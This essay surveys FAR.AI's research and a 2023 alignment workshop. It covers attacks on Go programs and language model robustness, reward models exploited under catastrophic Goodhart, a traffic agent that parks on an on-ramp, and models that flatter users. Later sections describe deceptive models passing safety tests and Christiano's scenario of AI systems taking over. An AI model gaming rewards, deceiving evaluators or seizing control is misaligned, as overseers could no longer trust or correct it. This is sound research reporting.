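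A defender of the essay partly agreed, but thought the amount of feedback could become enormous if people had to correct nearly every exploit separately. In the defender's most persuasive scenario, a company wants a system to far outperform people at some task. That takes a lot of training, and collecting fresh human judgments throughout is too expensive, so the company relies on a reward model that the system learns to exploit.

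The nine-round arms race, published a year later, partly supports both sides of this dispute. In each round, KataGo quickly learned to beat the current attacker over 95% of the time, roughly the correction the reader was counting on. But the attacker could usually win again after more training. A company might therefore be fine if it corrects its reward model often, but correcting it once before a long training run might not be enough. The experiment doesn't show how often is enough for a chatbot. Developers also usually penalize a chatbot for drifting far from its original behavior, a restriction the Go attacker didn't have.

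### From Go to language models

An obvious objection is that we can learn little about language models from a board game. KataGo learned by playing itself, whereas language models learn from the writing of millions of people, so they may not have the same kind of blind spot. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable.

FAR.AI's first reply was that Go should be one of the easiest places to achieve robustness, because the programs are far better than people, the rules allow only a limited set of moves, and the programs are trained specifically to beat an opponent. This argument is reasonable but not decisive. If self-play causes the flaw, Go also has a special disadvantage.

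Its second reply was to study language models directly. The essay had called for scaling laws for robustness, which describe how a model's resistance to attack changes as the model grows. Nikolaus Howe, who had commented on a draft of the essay, started such a project three months after it came out. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested models across a thousandfold range of sizes, mostly on classification tasks such as deciding whether an email is spam. ICML published the study in 2025.

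Among models that hadn't been trained against attacks, larger ones weren't reliably harder to fool. On movie reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, though, one model was more vulnerable than another one-fiftieth its size. Training against attacks helped models of every size, but when attacker and defender both doubled their computing power, the attacker came out ahead. That advantage shrank as models got larger, and Howe and colleagues think defenders might eventually win if the trend continues.

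This answers part of the objection by showing that language models have exploitable flaws and that making them bigger doesn't reliably remove them. Two of the tasks used human judgments of which answers are helpful or harmless, the kind of data that developers use to train reward models, so these classifiers were fairly close to the helpers in Gleave's essay. But the attacks came from programs built to find mistakes. Howe and colleagues didn't test the essay's main concern, that a main system trained against a helper would exploit it on its own. In the one task where models had to write answers, the larger models were consistently more robust, probably because their developers had given them safety training.

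Later work on reasoning models produced results much like those on search in Go. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's models usually became harder to attack when they reasoned for longer. The attacks' success rate often approached zero, with important exceptions. Search had likewise stopped the passing trick against KataGo, but the original ring attack still won 72% of games at 10 million visits. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit in smaller public models, but more reasoning consistently made the models less robust when an attacker had access to it. These findings are more encouraging than the Go results but don't refute them.

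### An academic problem presented to alignment researchers

Unlike most attempts to interest academics in alignment, the Go project mainly brought an academic subject to the forums. Gleave had already worked on adversarial policies as an academic problem, in an ICLR 2020 paper motivated by self-driving cars and automated trading. The Go paper's conclusion uses the same two examples. The argument about helpers is in the essay, which FAR.AI wrote for people who already cared about alignment. FAR.AI noted there that robustness had received plenty of attention from ML researchers but comparatively little from people worried about human extinction.

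That made it easy to recruit academics, and five of the Go paper's eleven authors had only university affiliations. Tony Wang at MIT invented the attacker's main search method and ran many of the experiments. Michael Dennis at Berkeley inspired the project by finding a board position that confused KataGo, and Yawen Duan, also at Berkeley, ran some of the first experiments. Berkeley professors Sergey Levine and Stuart Russell gave guidance. Pelrine was at both McGill University and FAR.AI. Gleave, who was also still at Berkeley, managed the project and wrote the core of the paper, while FAR.AI's engineers did much of the remaining testing.

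Dennis, Levine and Russell had all co-written the 2019 robot paper, so FAR.AI can't have drawn them to the problem. Wang, who went on to co-advise the sequel, is a better example of a new recruit. Another is Howe, whose affiliations include the University of Montreal and the research institute Mila. Pierre-Luc Bacon, a professor there, also advised on the scaling study.

Some outside researchers have continued the work, mostly for reasons of their own. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Ju, Wu and colleagues at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, built a Go network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers, and tested it on 24 games that FAR.AI had put online. Starting from positions with a ring on the board, FAR.AI's attacker beat an ordinary network 70.44% of the time and the mixed one only 23.91%. Ju and colleagues used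 FAR.AI's result and data directly, but they treat the ring as a problem of reading the whole board, and their aim is a stronger Go program. They also didn't retrain the attacker against their new network. Every defence that Tseng and colleagues tried did well until someone retrained the attacker against it.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah et al., 2025) extends the 2019 method to cooperative games. An attacker trained only to lower its teammate's score can refuse to help, which teaches the teammate nothing. Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the attacker's behavior to be the best response to at least one possible partner. Russell and Dennis are both authors, so the paper is better described as a continuation of the Berkeley group's own research than as a result of FAR.AI's influence. The paper too presents the problem as one of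 robustness.

Other papers use the Go result as an example. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes it as earlier work on attacking game-playing systems, then presents a faster method that needs no training. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), on language models that judge chess positions, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), on AI governance, both list it among their references, so the result has at least reached people who write about policy. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures how much computing power it takes to break a language model's safeguards, cites Howe and colleagues for the finding that size alone doesn't consistently improve robustness. It also finds that the benefits of size vary with the type of attack. Where it is clear how researchers used FAR.AI's work, they used the finding or the method, not the argument about helpers.

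Some of this research would have happened without FAR.AI. While Wang and colleagues were attacking KataGo, a group at DeepMind independently trained a program that beat a private copy of AlphaZero, the system KataGo's training is modeled on, in 65% of games at 800 visits. Martin Schmid, a member of that group, later co-wrote *Learning to Beat ByteRL* (Haluška and Schmid, 2024), which found that a program strong enough to beat a top-10 Chinese player at the card game Hearthstone was highly exploitable in a similar game. This line of work came from DeepMind and Charles University in Prague. FAR.AI and its co-authors added an attack on a program that anyone could download. Their attack worked against far more search, and a person could learn to carry it out.

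## Forum arguments turned into conference papers

In its Go research, FAR.AI took an academic problem and explained to alignment researchers why it mattered. Its researchers have also turned ideas from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum into papers that an ML reviewer could judge. The easiest idea to turn into a paper was a technique for looking inside a language model.

### From the logit lens to the tuned lens

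A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each word, it holds a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and every layer adds to the values in that list. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for each possible next word.

In 2020, the blogger nostalgebraist published the LessWrong post *interpreting GPT*, which describes taking GPT-2's hidden state partway through its layers and converting it into predictions as though the model had finished. The predictions made intuitive sense and moved closer to the final answer from layer to layer. Nostalgebraist called this method the logit lens and hadn't seen anyone else report it.

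The logit lens needs no training, and several research groups went on to use it, but it works badly on some later models. As Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, showed, its top prediction for two of them was often just the word the model had read last, in more than half the layers. One likely reason is that early layers store information in a different format from late ones, so the final conversion misreads them. Belrose and colleagues trained a small correction for each layer:

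TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

Here h is the hidden state at that layer, A is a matrix that transforms it, and b shifts the result. Training adjusts A and b to bring the early prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction. Because the target is the model's output and not the true next word, training doesn't reward the lens for learning information that the model lacks.

The corrected lens gave much better early predictions on every family of models they tried. They also used it to detect prompt injections, commands that an attacker hides in a model's input. On nine multiple-choice tests, they flagged any input whose predictions changed from layer to layer in an unusual way. This separated attacks from normal inputs perfectly or almost perfectly on five of the tests. They also ran the kind of comparison that reviewers look for, against an older method that looks only at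 the middle layer, and the older method did at least as well on eight of the nine.

Six of the eight authors belonged to EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, and two to FAR.AI. The last author was Steinhardt, one of the two professors whose laboratories had tried out FAR.AI's engineers in 2022. The authors thank nostalgebraist for discussions and cite a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, alongside classic work on probability. FAR.AI cites the paper by Belrose and colleagues as an arXiv preprint, so it was more a forum idea in academic form than a conference success.

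The conference paper kept almost all of the original post, because the post was an observation about GPT-2 that came with code and didn't depend on any view about the dangers of AI.

### When a flawed measure becomes the target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If a city pays its police by the number of arrests, it will get more arrests but not necessarily less crime. Training against a reward model turns an imperfect measure into a target. Gleave's essay on vulnerable helpers had described this danger in words, and two alignment researchers, Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, wanted to know when it follows mathematically.

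The series began on LessWrong with Thomas (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, which splits the measured score, or proxy reward, into two parts:

U = V + X

V is an output's true utility, or how good it really is, and X is the error in measuring it. Suppose someone selects only the outputs whose score U is above a threshold, then keeps raising the threshold. Whether the selected outputs' V goes up depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. Extreme values become rare quickly in a light-tailed distribution such as human height, where nobody is twice as tall as average, and slowly in a heavy-tailed one such as wealth, where a few people are thousands of times richer than average.

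When the error is independent of the true utility V, the effect of raising the threshold depends on the error's tail. If the tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than V's, the surviving outputs eventually become no better on average than ones picked without looking at the score. This happens because a very high score can come from a very good output or a very large error, and the errors are far more common. Thomas and Kwa called this failure catastrophic Goodhart. If the error's tail is light enough and V has no upper limit, the average V of the surviving outputs grows without limit as the threshold rises.

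Readers of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* liked that someone had used actual mathematics, and one was pleased that it connected to "an existing, normal field of academia". But another reader objected to the word "catastrophic", because ending up where you started isn't very bad, and imagined an AI company concluding that it could safely go full speed ahead. A reply defended the word, saying that ML researchers already say "catastrophic forgetting" when a model loses one skill while learning another, so the phrase should sound familiar to them.

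A more serious objection was that errors aren't independent of quality. A smart expert can usually judge a research proposal fairly well, but if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation, the manipulation causes the judgment to fail, so the error isn't random.

A year later, Kwa returned to the problem in *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* (2024), replacing the threshold with a setup much closer to how companies train chatbots. The paper also drops the independence assumption from its main result, which it describes as the weakest part of the earlier post. The idea had therefore received some review on the forum before it reached any formal reviewer.

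### A penalty that costs almost nothing

With the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model, chatbot training tries to maximize

average U − β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

where β sets how strict the penalty is. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to measure how far one probability distribution P is from another distribution Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

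The formula takes the ratio of each output's probability under the new model to its probability under the original, then averages the logarithm of that ratio over the new model's outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time is about 0.02 nats away from a fair coin. Researchers hope that a model that stays close to the original will keep producing outputs that the reward model scores accurately.

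Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this hope fails when the errors have a heavy tail. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. If the original model's proxy reward has a heavy tail and a finite average, then however high a reward and however small a KL you choose, some new model has a higher average proxy reward and a smaller KL.

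If the true utility V has a light tail, a tiny KL divergence also means that the average V barely moves. The proxy reward can therefore go to infinity while the outputs are no better than before. Neither result requires the errors to be independent.

An example shows how little KL divergence this takes. Suppose that the chance of an error above t is 1/t², and take t to be a million. The original model then produces an output with an error that large once in a trillion tries. Suppose a new model produces one once in a thousand tries and otherwise behaves as before. These outputs add at least 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 to the average proxy reward. The KL is about 0.001 × ln(10⁻³ / 10⁻¹²), again roughly 0.02 nats, so the new model is as close to the original as the bent coin is to the fair one.

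The KL is even smaller for more extreme outputs. If t is a billion, the new model gains the same 1,000 by producing one only once in a million tries, and the KL falls to about 0.00003 nats. With a light tail, by contrast, where the chance of an error above t is e⁻ᵗ, producing errors of a million once in a thousand tries would require a KL of about 1,000 nats, because the original model would practically never make one.

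Kwa and colleagues prove that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the average V of the best model under the penalty goes to infinity as β shrinks to zero. In this case an imperfect reward model is good enough, and optimizing it harder keeps helping.

*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* also warns that someone watching the new model's outputs would have trouble telling it from the original. Kwa first wrote that telling them apart could be impossible. A reader pointed out that the model could learn the extreme outputs only if they came up in training, and that their enormous rewards would then be trivial to spot in the records. Kwa called this a fair criticism and changed "impossible" to "difficult".

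The theorem also shows only that these bad models exist, and training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL would both keep growing, which could leave room for real improvement. Developers can also avoid the problem by capping the reward. But a cap is a drawback when the true reward has a heavy tail, as with an AI that trades stocks, because it gives the AI no reason to prefer an enormous gain to a large one.

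Another fix is to penalize chi-squared divergence instead of KL. A later comment on the first forum post recommends a paper that Cassidy Laidlaw published at ICLR in 2025, which takes this approach. Chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio of the two probabilities, while KL grows only with the ratio's logarithm. In the example with 1/t², the change that has a KL divergence of 0.02 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about a million. However, this penalty equally penalizes a new model for doing something brilliant that the original almost never did, so it is most useful when the original is already very capable.

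### Testing real reward models

Most of the argument so far had already appeared in a forum post. In the paper, Kwa and colleagues also tested whether two public reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 strings of random text with each model. With the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, they also scored 16,000 passages of more natural text written by a chatbot, Llama 7B-chat.

The scores of the natural passages looked roughly like a bell curve, which has a light tail. Starling's scores on random text were harder to interpret. Random sampling also rarely finds one-in-a-trillion outputs, so the researchers ran a search program that altered text step by step to raise its score. The best text it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. It was also such gibberish that if the chatbot wrote it 1% of the time, the KL would be 13.35 nats. Average reward would rise by only about 0.02,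 a much worse trade-off than the one in the example.

So catastrophic Goodhart probably isn't happening in these two reward models. But the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and a light-tailed score suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

The positive theorem implies that harder optimization should be safe when errors are light-tailed. But Leo Gao and two co-authors found in 2023 that optimizing a reward model too hard makes the outputs worse, even when the errors seem light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that the errors depend on output quality after all, as forum readers had been saying since the first post.

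Even a mild dependence can ruin the positive result. An example of this first appeared in a forum comment and is now in a footnote to the paper. Let true utility follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Give ordinary outputs, those with V between −1 and 1, errors with a standard deviation of 2, and give all the others no error at all. There is less error here than if every output had it, yet selection stops working, because almost every output with a very high score is an ordinary one with a lucky error. (Both versions say the average V falls to 0 as the threshold rises. It should approach 1, since outputs near 1 need the least luck, but either way it stops growing.)

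The heavy-tail theorem is correct but may not describe current reward models, and the light-tail theorem rests on an assumption that is probably false. The most useful conclusion for practitioners is that the KL penalty can't be the whole reason training on human feedback works as well as it does, and that they can't count on the penalty to keep working with rewards from stock markets or other heavy-tailed real-world sources.

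NeurIPS accepted *Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Kwa and colleagues, as a poster in 2024, and the website of that year's ICML lists an earlier version. None of the three authors gave a university affiliation. Kwa was independent and worked from FAR.AI's shared office, Thomas had since joined Anthropic, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso was a researcher at FAR.AI. MATS, a training program for new alignment researchers, lists the paper among its fellows' work, and the Long-Term Future Fund funded it. In a comment on the first post, one of its authors thanked Garriga-Alonso for helping to write the paper and deal with the review process, and this help was FAR.AI's main contribution.

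### Whether networks learn to plan

The third idea was more ambitious and much harder to test. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and four co-authors published *Risks from Learned Optimization* as a series on the Alignment Forum and as a paper. They asked whether training could produce a network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and called such a network a mesa-optimizer.

If so, its goal might not be the one its designers intended. Suppose a robot learns to find the exit in buildings where every exit has a green sign. It might actually have learned to look for green signs, and in a building with green signs on the closets, it would plan a very good route to a closet. Hubinger and co-authors also argued that a mesa-optimizer might become deceptively aligned, pretending to have the right goal until training ended.

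In 2019 there were no clear examples of mesa-optimizers to study. FAR.AI looked for one in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a warehouse worker has to push boxes onto marked squares. The worker can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. Players have to think ahead because one careless move can make a level impossible.

Researchers at DeepMind had already built a network that played Sokoban surprisingly well. Nobody had programmed it to search or given it a model of the game. It learned by trial and error, gaining 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box on a target, and losing 0.1 for every step. Still, it solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move, as a person would. That suggested it was planning, but learned rules of thumb might produce the same behavior.

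Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the network at FAR.AI on 900,000 levels. It has 1.29 million parameters, which is tiny by modern standards. It runs through its three layers three times before each move and carries its hidden state over to the next. The hidden state has the same layout as the board, with a separate list of numbers for each square.

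They trained probes to look for a plan in those numbers. A probe is a very simple formula meant to read one fact from a network's hidden state. Their best probe predicted, for every square, which way a box would next leave it, if at all. It correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. That is further ahead than most levels require, since the median solution to an ordinary training level is 30 steps.

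But a probe can pick up information that the network never uses. To check whether the network used this information, the researchers edited the hidden state so that the probe would read "up" instead of "right", for example, then watched where the box went. The move changed as intended 49.3% of the time. Some of the failures were edits that would have got a box stuck, which the network tended to override. When the researchers tried all three other directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box, the rate rose to 82.5%. The plan is mostly about the boxes, and the worker's path largely follows from it. Editing the worker's predicted path succeeded only 7.1% of the time by the first measure and 20.7% by the second.

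### Walking in circles to finish a plan

Taufeeque and colleagues also described a behavior they called pacing, in which the worker sometimes walks in a small loop without touching a box, even though every step lowers the score. They counted 13,702 of these loops on medium-difficulty levels and suspected that the network had learned to delay until its plan was ready.

The timing fits, since most loops began within the first five steps of a level. The plan was also worse when a loop started than at the same point in other games. It then improved faster during the loop, by 0.96 points per step on a 100-point scale compared with 0.60. But these are differences between averages, the underlying values overlap a lot, and some loops could be accidents.

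Better evidence came from giving the network extra time without making it move. When the researchers made it stand still for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early loops disappeared. In another test, they made it stand still when it was about to walk in a loop, for as many steps as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of the levels, it then made exactly the same moves as it would have after the loop, for the next 30 steps or more. Versions trained with a smaller penalty for waiting than for moving waited instead of walking many of the loops.

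The scoring makes it understandable that training would produce this. A six-step loop loses 0.6 points, while finishing a level earns 10, so the delay is worthwhile if it makes finishing even slightly more likely. It is still striking that a network this small learned through simple trial and error to give up points for extra thinking time.

### A second study, with Krueger's group

While FAR.AI was doing this work, a group around Krueger was studying the same kind of network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used similar probes and built levels where both a short route and a long route worked. The network normally takes the short route, so they edited its hidden state to try to make it plan and follow the long one.

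Edits to the worker's route succeeded 98.8% of the time at the network's last layer, compared with 27.8% for random edits of the same size. Edits to a box's route succeeded 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random edits. FAR.AI's researchers called these toy levels, which is reasonable because Bush and colleagues made the 200 levels of each type by flipping and rotating 25 designs. The success rates from the two studies aren't comparable, since FAR.AI changed single moves on hard levels and Bush and colleagues changed whole routes on easy ones. But the two groups got similar answers from different tests, which makes the result more convincing.

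Bush and colleagues also watched the network form plans. It seemed to extend paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time until they met. Sometimes it started with an obvious route, ran into an obstacle, and switched to a longer one. During training, the readable plans appeared at about the same time as the network's ability to benefit from extra thinking time, as you would expect if one caused the other.

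Three of the five authors were at Cambridge, Krueger was by then at Mila and the University of Montreal, and Garriga-Alonso was again the only one from FAR.AI. ICLR published the paper in 2025. This is the clearest example of university researchers working with FAR.AI on a question from the forums, but FAR.AI didn't introduce Krueger to that question. He had co-written an ICML 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal, as the robot with the green signs did.

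### Taking the planner apart

The two studies disagreed about whether the network searches, meaning it generates several plans and chooses the best. Bush and colleagues thought its behavior looked like search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues thought, with low confidence, that it probably didn't search, because they had looked for a score attached to each plan and found none.

The sequel, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), goes a long way toward settling this. Instead of using probes, the researchers read the network's numbers directly. Each square has 96 of them, 32 per layer, and 59 of the 96 hold pieces of the plan. For example, a high value in one of them means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing the network's memory of those 59 cut its success rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by only 10.5%. Erasing a random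 37 of the 59 still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't only due to how many they erased.

They then worked out from the network's weights how it builds a plan:

1. The network marks a first step next to each box and each target.
2. On every pass through the layers, it extends these paths by a few squares, preferring to go straight and turning when it can't.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it, so that another can take its place.
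4. If two paths still compete for the same box, each weakens the other until the stronger one wins.

The last step resembles choosing between plans, and the missing score is the strength of the path. To test this account, the researchers multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4. After this change, the network could solve a level on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. The researchers analyzed one network in detail and found the same main parts in four others.

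Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one. They also found a small mismatch between what the network learned and what its training rewarded. Training deducts points for every step, so the network should prefer short paths, but its path values don't depend on length. It usually takes the shorter path only because that one joins up first. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths.

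How much this proves depends on the definition of a mesa-optimizer. Taufeeque and colleagues count any AI that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning, and the Sokoban network surely qualifies. Hubinger and co-authors' stricter definition requires the system to contain an explicit objective and search for whatever scores highest on it. The Sokoban network compares paths, but its preference for getting boxes onto targets seems to be spread through the connections that build those paths, and nobody has found a separate objective that one could read or replace. I'd say the network meets most of the stricter definition. The mismatch is also harmless, because the network still puts the boxes where its designers wanted them.

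### What the papers left out

The table compares each paper with its forum source.

| Paper | Forum source | Main changes | University co-authors | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belrose and colleagues | Nostalgebraist's logit lens | A trained correction, more models, a comparison with an older method | Berkeley, Toronto, Boston University | arXiv |
| Kwa and colleagues | Posts by Thomas and Kwa | Formal proofs for chatbot training, tests of reward models | None | NeurIPS 2024 |
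| Bush and colleagues | *Risks from Learned Optimization* | A measurable definition of planning, probes and edits | Cambridge, Montreal | ICLR 2025 |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 and 2025 | *Risks from Learned Optimization* | Pacing, then an account of the weights | None | arXiv |

The conference papers kept the mathematics and the questions about mechanism largely intact, but mostly left out the reasons for asking those questions. Thomas and Kwa's first post applies their result to a plan that many forum readers cared about, in which an AI that nobody fully trusts writes alignment research and people pick out the good proposals. The plan works only if judging proposals is much easier than writing them, and prominent alignment researchers disagree about whether it is. If human judgment has heavy-tailed errors, picking the highest-rated proposal could be no better than picking one at random.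 The paper's main text is about chatbots and omits this application, though it was arguably the most important one.

Kwa's 2024 post also distinguishes catastrophic Goodhart from a treacherous turn, the forum term for an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to act against people. In both cases, a system acts normally almost all the time and then does something extreme. But a treacherous AI understands its situation and chooses when to act, whereas a model with the Goodhart problem produces extreme outputs at random. Forum readers needed this explanation because they would think of a treacherous turn first. The main text of the NeurIPS paper omits it, presumably because few people at NeurIPS would have made the connection.

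The Sokoban papers differ in how much of the forum argument they leave out. Bush and colleagues don't cite *Risks from Learned Optimization*. They present their work as a question about planning in reinforcement learning, and as relevant to language models that learn to reason. FAR.AI's own papers keep the link to the forum argument. Its 2024 paper opens with mesa-optimizers that might have the wrong goals, and suggests that knowing an AI's goals could help us judge whether it is happy, if its welfare matters. FAR.AI told its supporters in *2024 Year in Review* (2024) that it had studied Sokoban to prepare for potential misalignment.

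The three Sokoban papers could not test deceptive alignment because the network sees only walls, boxes and targets and has no information about its own training. Leaving out deception was good scientific practice, but it meant reviewers never had to judge the most alarming part of the forum argument, so an academic could accept everything in the papers and still think deceptive AI is science fiction.

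FAR.AI has since returned to studying deception, now using language models, which are much better suited to it. Its *All Publications* list includes a 2025 study of what happens when developers train a model against a lie detector. The model can become more honest or just get better at fooling the detector. It became more honest when the detector caught most lies and the KL penalty was high. The KL penalty was therefore useful against lying, even though in theory it fails against heavy-tailed errors.

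## The San Francisco workshop of February 2023

On February 27 and 28, 2023, speakers at a meeting in San Francisco gave talks to 80 machine-learning researchers about AI systems that deceive their developers and take control from people. These were the more alarming parts of the forum argument, which researchers could leave out when writing for reviewers. FAR.AI now lists the meeting as the first of its Alignment Workshops.

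OpenAI had released ChatGPT three months before the workshop. Microsoft had just added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, and the chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, was starting arguments with users. Several speakers used it as an example. In *AGI Safety* (2023), a talk that December, Gleave recalled sensing "a bit of hesitation" in February about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. GPT-4, which came out two weeks after the workshop, surprised him.

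### Who organized it

Researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Cambridge and NYU organized the workshop. FAR.AI's event page, *San Francisco Alignment Workshop*, credits researchers from companies and universities, not FAR.AI. The workshop was apparently held at OpenAI, since Steinhardt (2023) said "we're at OpenAI" in *Aligning Massive Models*. Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI, introduced speakers and kept time. Steinhardt also said that "Richard" had told him to talk only about problems.

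FAR.AI's participant count for the year also excludes this meeting. *What's New at FAR.AI* reports roughly 150 participants from two other workshops, the International Dialogue on AI Safety and the New Orleans Alignment Workshop. New Orleans alone had about 140, so the total can't include the 80 people in San Francisco. By contrast, Tan (2024) states in *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* that FAR.AI hosted the New Orleans workshop.

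FAR.AI had ties to people at the workshop. Perez, one of its founders, gave a short talk, and Steinhardt's laboratory had tried out its engineers. FAR.AI may have helped in a small way, but there is no record of it. Most likely it took over a series that other people had started, in which case it can't take credit for whatever this first meeting achieved.

The program had seven main talks and 19 short ones. Professors gave most of the short talks, but Steinhardt was the only professor among the main speakers. Two of the main talks covered research already under way at AI companies. Jan Leike of OpenAI spoke about training with human feedback and supervising AI on hard tasks, and Chris Olah of Anthropic spoke about interpretability. The other five explained why AI was a cause for concern and what academics could do about it.

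### From present failures to future ones

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in *Opening Remarks* (2023) that the aim was to expose mainstream ML researchers to ideas from alignment. He thought the two fields had started out similarly, with people in both asking science-fiction questions. The AI winter followed, a long period when computers were too slow for neural networks to do much. ML researchers learned to expect little, and they kept that attitude well into the 2010s, after it had stopped being justified. Alignment researchers kept asking about superintelligence, which sounded crazy to ML researchers, whose programs could barely read handwritten digits.

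Sutskever recommended a book by Arthur C. Clarke about experts who declared spaceflight and atomic energy impossible shortly before they happened. But in his account of AI's history, the first researchers made the opposite mistake and expected human-level AI within about five years. Experts have been badly wrong in both directions, so their past errors don't show how close AGI is. The rapid progress of the previous decade, which he also described, was much better evidence.

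Sutskever then explained why alignment gets harder as training methods change. People understand the data when a network learns from human translations, and they have a fair idea of what it will learn. Nobody knows exactly what a network learns from a huge amount of internet text. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training reinforces whatever scores well, adds creativity. AlphaZero used it to find a new way of playing a game that people had studied for thousands of years. Sutskever asked what would happen if a system that creative pursued goals in the real world, or wrote 100,000 lines of code that people couldn't fully understand. His last example was an AI that behaves in training as if it wants to be a doctor when it would rather be a YouTuber.

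Steinhardt tried to connect these worries to failures researchers could already see. His best example was a traffic simulator used by civil engineers, in which an AI controls one car and tries to keep traffic flowing smoothly. The simulator rewards the AI for raising the average speed of all the cars. A small network learned to merge smoothly, but a larger one learned to block the on-ramp by parking on it, so that the cars already on the highway could go faster.

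If ten cars are moving at 30 miles per hour, and one stops so that the other nine can do 60, the average speed rises to 54. Rewarding short commutes instead would have ruled this out, but the two rewards seemed interchangeable until the network was big enough to exploit the difference.

Steinhardt saw the same pattern in language models. Above roughly 10 billion parameters, they began repeating users' beliefs back to them. They also gave less accurate answers to people who seemed less educated. Steinhardt expected training on human feedback to become an arms race between models and the people rating them. He defined deception as a misleading output that earns more reward than an honest one would, so that the definition wouldn't depend on whether a model has intentions.

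This was a very gentle introduction. Ajeya Cotra was the next speaker to take up this line of argument. Her writing had scored among the lowest in Gates and Burns's survey.

### Tests that a deceptive model would pass

In *“Situational Awareness” Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, Cotra (2023) asked what happens to safety tests when a model understands that it is a model, how its developers train it, and what its evaluators want to see. She called this understanding situational awareness. A model with enough of it might "play the training game", behaving well only while people can correct it.

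These ideas came from the forums. Cotra had posted *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* there in 2022, arguing that an AI takeover was more likely than not under three simplifying assumptions, one of which was that companies would race to build the most powerful models they could. In San Francisco she left out the probability and concentrated on measurement, which suited the audience better.

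She showed three imaginary graphs. In the first, a model with 10 billion parameters needs tens of thousands of examples to learn not to manipulate users, a model ten times larger needs a thousand, and an enormous one needs about three. The enormous model may just have learned to work out quickly what its developers want to see, so the trend may not be as encouraging as it looks.

The second graph was about code review. Suppose reviewers come in ten levels, from a hurried beginner to an expert with plenty of time. Developers train a model on feedback from level-three reviewers and find that its code also satisfies a level-nine reviewer. The model may have learned to act as if someone were always watching, which Cotra compared to believing in God. Or it may have learned that level ten is the best its developers can do, and that it can get away with anything a level-ten reviewer would miss.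 The same doubt applied to the third graph, in which a model learns not to manipulate people and then also stops putting bugs in code.

Audience members interrupted throughout. One suggested making sure that models can't tell whether they are in training. Cotra thought this worth trying but difficult, because a widely used model changes the world around it. A developer would have to convince a model in 2025 that it was still 2023 by removing every clue to the contrary. Another audience member said that code with flaws only a superhuman reviewer could find didn't sound so bad. Cotra agreed, as long as people only gave the model work they could check, but she expected competition to push companies to give it work they couldn't.

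The argument is sound within its limits, but it's awkward for experimenters because good behavior is never evidence against it. Cotra accepted that behavior alone couldn't settle the question. She proposed looking inside models, measuring their situational awareness, and running some tests on models with too little of it to fake good behavior.

### How it could end in a takeover

Paul Christiano, who ran the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, warned that his talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023), would be "a little bit on the crazier end". He argued in three steps.

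The first is that AI systems will be able to take over. Christiano imagined a world in which they write most code, run factories and investment firms, and would fight any war. Few people understand these activities in detail, so humans train AI systems on results and rely on other AI systems to catch bad behavior. If all of these systems wanted to disempower humanity, they would probably succeed. He thought they would have this ability even in good futures, where they don't use it. One listener pointed out that a failure of the power grid could already kill a large fraction of humanity. Christiano found that plausible, and said the next claim was the striking one.

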